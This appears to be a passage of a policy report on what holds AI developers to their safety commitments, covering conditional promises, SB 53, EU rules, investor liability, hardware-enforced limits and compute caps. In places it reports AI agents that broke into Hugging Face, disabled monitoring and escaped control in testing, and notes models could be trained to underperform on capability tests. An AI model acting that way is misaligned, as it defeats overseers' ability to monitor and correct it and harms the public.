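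ChinaTalk's argument supports a national slowdown much more than a pause by one company. If Anthropic paused alone, Chinese developers could still learn from OpenAI. A lead of several months also does not allow for a delay of several years. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower progress, which would probably require an agreement with China.

### Do rivals copy a good example?

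Amodei believes that one company's restraint can lead others to do more on safety, which he calls the "race to the top". Recruitment is one way he describes it working. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. If he is right, safety practices are strategic complements, meaning that one company's adoption gives others more reason to follow, at least where the practices help a company to hire.

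He has an interest in his account being true, and Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much a practice mattered to them.

The spread of safety frameworks is better evidence. METR had counted twelve by March 2025, a year and a half after Anthropic's first RSP. GovAI notes that many companies modelled theirs on Anthropic's, which suggests that the example mattered. However, METR had proposed the idea before Anthropic adopted it, and nine of the twelve appeared after companies had promised governments in Seoul to write them. Publishing a framework is also a much smaller sacrifice than holding back a model.

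Embedded evaluators are a more specific test case. In September, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to them in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, without waiting for anyone else. Altman soon said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, replied that "Dario is right" but did not announce a policy. So Anthropic's closest rival quickly matched its commitment, even though the measure has drawbacks for developers. Mowshowitz considers both commitments excellent but says neither company has fully provided the employee-like access it promised, partly because the evaluators would see valuable trade secrets.

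But the Hugging Face attack had already given both companies a reason to accept more oversight. Amodei argued that every developer should act as if the attack had happened to it. OpenAI might therefore have let evaluators in even if Anthropic had said nothing.

Matching is harder when it means slowing down. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asks the American government to support international tools for pacing. On 30 November, the day Amodei announced Anthropic's training delay, OpenAI called for shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*. In *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Lotz (2026) describes this as an echo of Anthropic's call for guardrails. It is too early to know whether any rival will match the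 delay itself.

Amodei admits that a company's example has more influence when the company is in the lead, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and he thinks even Anthropic's standards are badly inadequate. He also notes Amodei's remark that the approach still works to some extent from second place. That weakens the case for staying ahead whatever the consequences, because a company could lose some of its lead and keep much of its influence.

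### Promises that depend on competitors

A developer could avoid pausing alone by promising restraint only if others match it. In the duopoly, suppose one firm promises to cap its output at 3 if its rival does the same, and otherwise to produce 4. The rival can earn 18 by matching or 16 by refusing, so it matches. If it refuses anyway, the first firm still earns 16, compared with 13.5 under an unconditional cap. This works only if the rival believes the promise and each firm can check the other's output.

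Anthropic put three promises of this kind in an appendix to version 3.0 of its RSP.

| Condition | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| "We have developed or will imminently develop a highly capable model", together with "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed while it has a significant lead |
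| "strong evidence that all competitors who have developed, or will soon develop" such a model "are able to make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained" | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| "strong evidence that a competitor has implemented a risk mitigation" that is a significant improvement on Anthropic's own and that it "could implement at comparable (or lower) effort or cost" | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

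"Highly capable" refers to the AI R&D threshold, which Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had met. Under the February wording, the first promise then depends on whether a competitor will soon have such a model. The leading American companies are only a few months apart, so Anthropic could hardly have clear evidence that no competitor will.

The second promise requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. If there were four, and Anthropic had an independent 80% chance of getting the evidence for each, it would have evidence for all four only 41% of the time. A single careless competitor close behind would be enough to prevent both promises from applying. Anthropic feared this situation when it rewrote the policy. The company also acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether a condition holds. The one slowdown it has announced, a six-week delay, was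 voluntary and did not result from either promise.

The third promise is more likely to apply, because it takes only one competitor with a better and affordable safeguard to trigger it. GovAI welcomed it as support for a "race to the top" and urged other companies to make similar commitments, but a promise to make an effort is also the easiest to keep without changing much.

Earlier versions of the RSP set strict requirements and let Anthropic relax them in certain cases. The 2023 exception covered only extreme emergencies, but GovAI explains that Anthropic broadened it in the second version. Under the broader exception, Anthropic could lower its own safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and it said it would then press the American government to act. Version 3.0 instead starts with weaker requirements, which Anthropic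 needs a reason to strengthen. This difference matters most when nobody knows what competitors are doing, because the starting requirements then stay in place.

OpenAI's clause also starts from its full requirements and only allows OpenAI to reduce them. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced the clause six months after Anthropic had broadened its own exception, so companies may copy each other's exceptions as well as their safeguards. Fortune (2025) reports that the clause drew criticism. OpenAI must still be more protective than the careless rival, but the weaker the rival's safeguards are, the further OpenAI can lower its own. And when a dangerous model is already available elsewhere, OpenAI can more easily argue that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase overall risk.

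Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* says that certain safeguards would effectively reduce the risk to society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". Google DeepMind (2025) had earlier called security a "collective-action problem", because stopping the theft of one company's model does less good if thieves can steal a similar one elsewhere. This is a fair description of the problem, but it does not specify what the company will do if others fall short. Under Meta's 2025 framework, the threshold depends on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a model might fall below it because a rival had already released something equally dangerous.

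An explicit agreement to match each other's restraint could raise a legal problem. When both firms in the duopoly cap their output at 3, their combined profit rises by 4, but their customers lose 14 because they pay more and buy less. This looks like a cartel to a competition authority. The agreement benefits society only if producing two fewer units prevents more than 10 of harm to others. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

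Companies can share evidence about their safety practices more easily than they can agree on how fast to develop AI. Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI could help each company judge whether the other was controlling its risks. But Anthropic's second promise covers all relevant competitors, so one that refused to let evaluators in could still keep the promise from applying.

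## What can hold a developer to a published threshold?

A threshold holds only if breaking it would leave the developer worse off than keeping it. For that to happen, somebody has to find out about the breach, demand an explanation and impose a consequence. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* uses this three-part test of accountability, which comes from the political scientist Mark Bovens, to compare six systems of AI oversight. American regulation of medical devices that use AI does well because the Food and Drug Administration reviews evidence before a device goes on sale, hears experts in public and can withdraw its approval. The voluntary commitments of AI developers have the weakest design of the six.

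Developers face several other constraints besides their own word. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Constraint | Who can detect a breach | Who can act | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published text | Anyone, if the wording is clear | Nobody directly | Criticism |
| Internal bodies | Staff, directors, trustees | The board | Leaders overruled or replaced |
| Outside reviewers | People the developer lets in | Nobody directly | Embarrassment |
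| AI safety laws | Regulators, whistleblowers | State attorneys general, the European Commission | $1 million per violation in California, up to 3% of turnover in the EU |
| Securities law | Investors | Investors, the securities regulator | Compensation for investors' losses |
| Chips that enforce rules (proposed) | The chip itself | The chip itself | The computation stops |

### How firm is the wording?

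In December 2025 the research group SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve developers in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Its researchers wrote 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each. Commitments worded as "we will" scored higher than those worded as "we may". Two researchers divided the initial scoring between them, and two others reviewed every score.

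Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The benchmark was demanding, since aviation has had decades to develop its rules. But a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%, so developers could have promised much more without devising new provisions.

One criterion was whether a developer had promised to stop development if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Eight of the twelve scored 25% or less, and the other four scored 50%.

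| Developer | Promise | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | To halt further development at a Critical threshold | No promise to withdraw a released model |
| Anthropic | To pause training of more capable models | Weaker wording about models already in use |
| Meta | To stop development if safeguards fail | Applies only if the model "uniquely" enables the harm |
| xAI | That it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" | Applies only if the risk is "material and unjustifiable" |

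The scale is too coarse to show that OpenAI's promise to halt is much firmer than xAI's "may". Anthropic's score is also out of date, because it is for version 2.2 of the RSP and Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause in February 2026.

Even a firm promise of adequate safeguards is hard to check if nobody has defined "adequate". A developer could define it by stating, for example, that fewer than 1% of attempts to get past its filters will succeed. No developer had set such a standard, and none scored above 10% for measurable limits on misuse.

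xAI's record shows how cheaply a company can break a written promise. It had committed to sharing its test results, then released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the usual document describing them. Its draft framework also contained specific thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final version, published in August, left those thresholds out.

### Who inside the company can object?

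Employees are often the first to know about a breach. At Anthropic they can report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the company has promised to let them take complaints about that officer to the board. It has also promised not to retaliate, and not to use contracts that would discourage current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly. In early 2026 Anthropic added a way for staff to ask informally whether something might break the policy. GovAI notes that employees with ordinary clearance can read the unredacted Risk Reports, so quite a few people could notice if the public version was misleading.

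Somebody with authority must then act. SaferAI found that Anthropic was the only one of the twelve developers to have a clearly defined oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, outside its board. Since April 2026 Anthropic has had to brief the Trust regularly. But the Trust has no general veto over releases, so its strongest power is to appoint different directors, which takes longer than releasing a model.

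OpenAI gives a board committee more direct power, because the board can reverse a decision by the company's leaders. The South Korean company Naver leaves the final decision to its board or a risk committee. G42, an Emirati company, has a risk committee of senior managers and promises a yearly outside audit of whether it follows its framework. SaferAI rated both measures highly, but it had helped write the framework.

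Seven of the twelve developers had no provision for internal audit. Anthropic's yearly outside review covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its safeguards worked. A developer could therefore pass such a review even though its filters failed, if it had tested them on schedule and notified the right people.

### What can outside reviewers do?

Anthropic wants reviewers of its Risk Reports to know AI safety research well, have an incentive to be honest and be free of major conflicts of interest, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. Reviewers must say whether redactions materially change a report's conclusions, which the public is least able to judge. Anthropic argues that wider review is not yet feasible because no well-established organisations do this work. GovAI replies that committing to use such organisations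 would help create them.

Reviewers also need control over what they publish. In SaferAI's study, none of the twelve developers promised to let outside evaluators write their findings without interference. Anthropic later asked reviewers to publish within 30 days, which is an improvement, at least for the reports that request covers.

Embedded evaluators can see more than someone who reads a finished report. But they work inside the company with its permission, and an evaluator who wants to return next year has a reason to soften criticism. They can make a breach public, but they depend on customers, employees or a government to act on it.

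### What do the laws require?

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for catastrophic risks, according to the bill text published by Sidley. The requirement to "implement" the framework turns a company's own policy into a legal duty. eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53* reports that the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, said the aim was to make voluntary commitments enforceable.

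A developer must review its framework every year. It can change the framework at any time, but must publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days. ZwillGen, a law firm, explains that developers must also send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and may not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks or about following their frameworks. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as reproduced by Public.Law, allows developers to redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could therefore compare the published and full versions later.

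The law leaves each developer to choose its own capability threshold. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. If holding back a model would cost a developer $1 billion, the developer would have to incur a thousand maximum fines to match that cost. The fine alone is too small to make a developer keep an expensive promise, though a public finding that it had broken the law could do more damage.

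*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) reports that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's governor signed its version, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and it was due to take effect in January 2027. Like SB 53, it relies on developers to publish their own safety frameworks and set their own thresholds. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and fines rise from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones. A year after SB 53 passed, California still had to settle how detailed a framework must be, which largely determines how much anyone can enforce.

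The EU goes further, because its AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce serious risks regardless of their own policies. Developers can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give a framework to the EU's AI Office. METR (2025) published a template, based mainly on the Code, with sections on how the developer decides that a risk is acceptable and when it expects its models to reach higher risk tiers, which developers still define themselves.

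OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's duties under both systems. OpenAI will review the document at least once a year, and if it finds that it has not followed the EU Code, it will write a plan to fix the problem. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the limit would be $1.5 billion, enough to outweigh the cost of many delays.

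The United States has no comparable federal law. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed one that would let the government block dangerous models and impose fines that are linked to global revenue and rise with repeated violations, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight*. But a draft bill Anthropic shared with congressional offices leaked in October, and safety advocates said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The company agreed to revise it, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

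Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft only translated the company's June ideas into legal language and left out some things it wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that a company's draft shows what it is asking for. The draft would have overridden parts of state law. Mowshowitz reports that by the end of November Amodei was arguing that a federal law should be a minimum that states could exceed, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits.

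The White House Accord on Super Intelligence does not seem to have removed the pressure to stay ahead. In a list reprinted by Mowshowitz, the critic Nathan Calvin complains that Anthropic responded to the accord by saying "you can't do safety from second place".

### Did OpenAI follow its own framework?

The first dispute concerned OpenAI's voluntary policy. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, said that on a plain reading the models involved had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold. The models had worked independently over a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws. OpenAI did not directly answer when asked whether the models met the threshold's definition, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026).

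In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. The complaint was about the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May to meet its legal duties. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project said OpenAI should have published a risk tier in each of these categories for GPT-5.6, its earlier preview version and GPT-6 Astra, but had published none. OpenAI replied that it complied with the law and had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework instead, according to the Romanian outlet Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026).

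OpenAI has a reasonable defence for the missing tiers because it does not clearly promise to publish one for every model. It promises to use tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and to publish "details" of its assessments. It also calls its approach to manipulation exploratory.

The complaint about loss of control is stronger. OpenAI says it currently estimates how likely and how severe such harm would be. The Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework has no separate assessment of this risk, so an assessment under that policy alone might not fulfil the promise.

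California sued OpenAI on 16 November, but under older, broader laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges the company misled the public about safety and created a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI's spokesperson objected that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major developer has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

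The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If a court counted 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000. The larger threats are a court order to change how OpenAI tests its models and the loss of any profits from the alleged misconduct. The claims, on which no court has yet ruled, do not depend on whether a model crossed a threshold.

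### Can enforcement make promises vaguer?

When a law punishes a company for breaking its own promises, the company can protect itself by promising less. Suppose a firm promise to pause would earn a developer 1 unit more goodwill than a vague one, but there is a 20% chance that keeping it will later cost 15 units. If the fine for breaking it is 4 units, the developer makes the firm promise, because the expected fine of 0.8 is less than the 1 unit gained. If keeping the promise would then cost 15 units, the developer breaks it and pays the smaller fine.

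If the fine is 20, the developer would keep a firm promise, which would cost it 3 on average. That is more than the goodwill is worth, so it makes the vague promise instead. No fine would get this developer both to make the firm promise and to keep it. It would do both only if making the firm promise earned it more than 3, or if the law specified what the promise had to contain.

Anthropic's behaviour partly fits this prediction. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed and cited its RSP as an example of the practices the law would formalise. Just before the law took effect, however, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties and said the RSP would remain "our voluntary safety policy". Calvin calls the new framework weaker than the RSP and says it contains nothing binding about models used inside the company. SaferAI judged the RSP more comprehensive.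 Amodei defended the separate framework as necessary for flexibility.

But Anthropic's legal framework covers risks that version 3.0 of its voluntary policy, the RSP, leaves out, including cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons. A separate document may also be a convenient way to satisfy several laws at once.

OpenAI divided its promises in a similar way. The highest cyber tier in its legal framework is almost the same as the Critical threshold in its voluntary Preparedness Framework, but the promise to halt development at that level appears only in the voluntary framework. In the legal framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable.

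OpenAI's legal framework also covers harmful manipulation, although OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion closely in its voluntary policy. It counts an incident as severe at 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, far below the thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in the Preparedness Framework. Both companies therefore cover more risks in the documents that California can enforce, but OpenAI keeps its firmest promise outside them, and Anthropic seems to have done the same. It is impossible to know how they would have written these documents without the law.

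Anthropic said that SB 53 would stop developers from quietly abandoning their commitments. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic publicly abandoned its promise to pause. Even if its Responsible Scaling Policy had been its framework under SB 53, the law would have required the company only to publish the change and explain why it made it.

Calling a promise voluntary may not protect a company from all liability. California Attorney General Rob Bonta claims in a complaint that OpenAI's public assurances about safety were deceptive. The complaint also quotes OpenAI's admissions that its agents had disabled monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. Enforcement can therefore discourage honesty, because companies that expect their safety research to be quoted in lawsuits may publish less of it.

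### Statements to investors

Anthropic took on another kind of liability when it sold shares to the public. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers in such an offering can sue over a materially false statement or misleading omission in the prospectus, generally without proving that the company meant to deceive them. If a company sold $50 billion of shares and they lost 10% of their value when the truth became known, it could owe about $5 billion, or 5,000 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53.

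This may be why Anthropic updated its prospectus so quickly as it approached its AI R&D threshold. A company without that duty could have waited for its next Risk Report.

Securities law protects investors from being misled, so it does not oblige a company to keep a threshold. A company that warns investors it may change its safety policy, and then does so, has probably not deceived them. People harmed by a model could not sue under these rules unless they had also bought shares. Because a long pause could reduce the share price, investors may prefer the company to continue development.

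### Could chips enforce the promise?

Every constraint so far punishes a developer after a breach. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes AI chips that could prevent one. Each chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that controls everything going in and out. This processor could check how the chip was being used and block any computation that broke a set of rules. Trying to open the enclosure would erase the secret keys that the chip needs to prove what it has done, and could also destroy the chip by burning out tiny fuses.

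The strength of the commitment depends on who can change the rules. If the chip's owner can, the rules bind no more than a company policy does. But the owner could give that power to someone else, or give it up until a set date. For example, a developer could program its chips to block any training run above a certain size for six months. The chips would track the computing power used across the whole cluster and stop the run at the limit. Managers could not lift the limit before the six months ended, even if they changed their minds.

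These chips are still a proposal. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early ones to be less secure and to support only simple rules. The chips would have to withstand tampering by governments, and everyone relying on them would need to trust the factories that made them.

A chip could also enforce a limit on computing power much more easily and reliably than a capability threshold, although compute is only a rough guide to danger. In principle, chips could test a model regularly during training and stop the training if it scored too high. But a developer could train the model to do badly on the tests, and Petrie and colleagues regard preventing this as a very difficult open problem.

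A developer could also train on chips that have no enclosure. If 30% of its chips had none, a run that would take three months on all its chips could be completed on those alone in about ten months, assuming they worked equally well. The rule would only delay the run, unless the developer put all its chips under the same control or let outsiders check how it used the rest.

Whoever writes the chips' security updates could also use them to loosen the rule, and Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips might have to install an update every three months or stop working. But if nobody could change the rule, the developer couldn't correct mistakes in it. If Anthropic had locked its 2023 threshold for self-copying models into its chips for two years, it would have been stuck with that threshold for a year after deciding it was in the wrong place.

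## Can a rule respond to new evidence and still bind?

A fixed limit may stay too high or too low for years, but a company that can change its own limit may loosen it as soon as following it becomes expensive. Someone outside the company could instead set the limit and adjust it as evidence arrives. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) work out when this is the best rule available.

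In one theoretical model, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology, by developing it further or deploying it more widely, and cannot scale it back down. The technology may be good or bad for society, and at first nobody knows which. Scaling up provides information but risks lasting harm. Waiting can also provide information, but it delays any benefits. The two kinds of learning can interact, since a side effect may appear only after a product has been in wide use for some time. A regulator oversees the firm, but the firm knows at least as much as the regulator and is more eager to scale up, because it bears only part of the harm or takes a disproportionate share of the gains.

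An adaptive speed limit is a cap on how far the firm may scale up a technology by each date. The cap never falls, and how quickly it rises depends on what the regulator has learned. The regulator sets the cap to match the pace it would choose if it ran the firm itself with only its own information.

Suppose a firm can scale a technology up to 10 units over two years. Each unit benefits society by 1 a year if the technology is good and harms it by 3.5 if the technology is bad. There is an 80% chance that it is good, so the average net benefit of a unit is 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1 a year. In the second year, running at least 2 units produces a test result. Half the time, the result proves that the technology is good. Otherwise, it lowers the chance to 60%, and each unit then does an average net harm of 0.8 a year.

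The firm bears only 1 of the 3.5 units of harm. It expects to gain 0.6 per unit at the start and 0.2 even after a bad result, so without a limit it would scale up to 10 immediately.

| Rule | Units in first year | Units in second year | Value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 10 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Permanent cap of 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Cap of 2 that rises to 10 on a fixed date | 2 | 10 | 1.2 |
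| Adaptive speed limit | 2 | 10 after a good result, 2 after a bad one | 4.4 |

In this example, both fixed caps are worse than no limit. The permanent cap wastes a good technology, and the cap that rises on a fixed date lets the firm expand even after a bad result.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's Theorem 1 proves that no rule, including taxes and rewards, guarantees society more than the speed limit does in the worst case, when the regulator does not know how much more the firm knows or exactly how keen it is to scale up. If the firm knows nothing extra, the speed limit does as well as the regulator running the technology itself, which is the best the regulator can do. If the firm knows more, it may choose to stay below the cap. In the example, the firm would stop expanding only if it thought the chance of a good technology was below 50%. Society needs that chance to be at least 78%, so it also benefits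 whenever the firm stops. The proof extends this to firms that hold back to keep their options open.

A regulator may want to replace its rule later if the firm behaves strategically to influence the next one, if the regulator learns that the firm is not the kind it feared, or if the regulator loses the incentive to follow through once the technology has grown. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove (Theorem 2) that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule with the best worst-case guarantee that avoids all three problems. Some other rules offer the same guarantee but pay the firm to scale up to the cap, and the regulator would later want to stop paying so that a firm with private bad news could stop early.

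This regulator does not have to bind itself, because when the time comes to act, its best choice is still the one it had planned. Kydland and Prescott's government, by contrast, would always be tempted to abandon its plan and build the levee.

### Why can't a company do this for itself?

A company that sets its own speed limit is both the regulator and the firm. In the example, it does best by running 10 units in both years, so a limit of 10 would not restrain it. If it promised to stay at 2 after a bad result, it would want to break the promise when the result came, because it would still gain 0.2 from each extra unit.

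The proof also requires a regulator that can see how far the technology has scaled and can impose a penalty that no firm would accept. The regulator may know less than the firm, but its information must be reliable, and much of the evidence about frontier models comes from their developers. The regulator would also lose the benefit of Theorem 2 if lobbying changed its priorities. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set, monitor and enforce the limits.

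They also doubt that AI needs such limits yet. They think a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments was premature, because continued scaling taught people a great deal without causing significant harm. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### What can a regulator fix before it understands safety research?

An adaptive limit requires a regulator that keeps learning and adjusting. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks how much a regulator would lose by fixing shares of computing power at the start and never changing them.

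In Gan's model, one developer goes through 18 months of rapid progress, ending with AI that outperforms top experts. The developer starts by using 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. If it keeps these shares, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Gan takes that figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and does not present it as an estimate.

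The regulator can move compute into safety research within two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, and no capability milestone may arrive more than 12 months late. If all the extra compute comes from customer services, the developer can raise safety research's share of compute to 14.77% and keep it there. That lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 58%.

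The regulator must choose a rule before it knows how safety research works. Gan considers 13 possibilities, which differ in how productive safety research is, whether its lessons carry over to stronger models, and whether it also makes models more capable, among other things. A rule's regret is the extra chance of catastrophe compared with what a regulator who knew the truth would have chosen. Minimax regret means picking the rule whose largest regret is smallest. For example, if one rule has regrets of 0 and 8 points in two cases, and a second rule has regrets of 4 and 5, the regulator picks the second, although its average regret is slightly higher.

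The loss from committing early was at most 0.15 percentage points in the ten cases where safety research does not improve capabilities, and up to 5.90 points in the other three. When Gan varied other assumptions in 12 ways, the loss was at most 1.13 points in the ten cases and between 7.2 and 10.7 points in the worst of the other three.

The gap arises because models improve sooner when safety research also advances capabilities. Customers then lose less, so an informed regulator could have fit more safety research within the same limits. In the ten other cases, the amount of safety research that fits within the limits does not depend on how that research works, and the same rule is nearly the best in all of them. Finding out whether safety research advances capabilities would eliminate the 5.90 points of regret, but finding out whether it is unproductive would not reduce them.

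These figures may overstate the case for early commitment, because Gan compares a constant rule only with other constant rules. A schedule that does more of the safety research early lowers the chance of catastrophe to 51%, almost 7 percentage points below the best constant rule. A regulator could also fix such a schedule in advance, but Gan does not test how well it would do if chosen before anyone knows how safety research works. A rule with low regret can also leave a high risk of catastrophe. In one of the 13 cases, where danger continues after the 18 months, the chosen rule leaves a 99% chance.

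Gan assumes that the developer has no aims of its own and that the regulator can see and control how it uses compute. In practice, even a company's own records may be rough. Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6% of its research compute, but Gan notes that this estimate relied on best-effort labels for a single week.

### Four limits proposed in late 2026

Developers and forecasters proposed several limits of this kind in November and December 2026. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for capability research applies to "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", as quoted in Häggström's (2026) *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. The wait may get longer over time, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, but Anthropic decides whether to lengthen it.

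Amodei proposes a law with a starting wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could increase substantially. This is closer to Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit, because only an outside body could adjust the wait.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a limit on pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text, and loss measures how badly it predicts. He would express the limit as perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options the model chooses between. A model that typically gives the correct next piece a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower perplexity. Developers would agree not to go below a common level until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training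 perplexity as a pacing proposal*).

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a cap on an input to research, under which a company could use at most 15% of its compute to make models more capable, compared with 64% in the paper's example. The company would log every computing job, use AI and human reviewers to classify the jobs, and publish the totals after an independent audit.

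| Limit | Trigger | Who verifies it | When it ends | Main loophole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's wait | A model advances the frontier | Anthropic | After 14 days | Capability research labelled as safety research |
| Amodei's proposed law | A model has significantly greater capabilities | Outside evaluators with access to the company | After 60 to 90 days, or longer if the agency decides | A series of small improvements |
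| OpenAI's proposed loss limit | Perplexity falls to an agreed level | Nobody named | When monitoring reaches a milestone | Improvements after pretraining |
| 15% compute cap | A start date | An independent auditor | When a more durable policy replaces it | Capability research labelled as other work |

Only the cap applies regardless of what the models can do, so nobody has to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The cap avoids the problem that made Anthropic's biology and AI R&D thresholds hard to apply, but it would also slow research that turned out to be harmless.

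A waiting period differs from a capability threshold because the permitted level rises as models improve. The fixed alternative is a freeze, under which companies may never use models above a chosen level for AI research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, written for the AI Futures Project, elifland and romeo (2026) judge compute caps about as good as waits and freezes, or slightly better. Politics aside, they would combine a cap with a wait or freeze, because a cap slows research immediately and a wait or freeze has longer-term benefits.

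All four limits could allow unused progress to build up. Under a loss limit, researchers would keep finding better training methods that they could not yet use at full scale, and might apply them all when the limit ended. A compute cap leaves computing power that a company could quickly move back into capability research, and a wait leaves a stronger model ready for use. Larsen and colleagues think a temporary limit is still worthwhile unless the burst of progress afterward does more harm than the extra time does good. Raising the limit gradually could reduce the burst.

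### How much time would these limits buy?

Nearly all the published estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up AI research. Lifland used it to estimate the effects of both waits and of Anthropic's six-week delay to its next training run. He generously assumed that a 60- to 90-day wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model. His figures are medians from a wide range of possible outcomes. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) applies the latest version of the group's model to artificial superintelligence (ASI). Larsen and Dean's figure is a rough estimate for a 15% cap that starts in January 2027.

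| Limit | Milestone | Modelled delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
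| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 15% compute cap | Rapid self-improvement by AI | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

A wait has a larger effect than the training delay because it applies to each new model and because slower research delays later models. Suppose the speed of research is proportional to the capability of the model doing it, and that capability would double every six months without a wait. If researchers must always use a model from two months earlier, the monthly growth rate s satisfies s = (ln 2/6) × e^(−2s), which gives about 0.095. Each doubling then takes 7.3 months, so a two-month wait delays the third doubling by almost four months, from month 18 to almost month 22.

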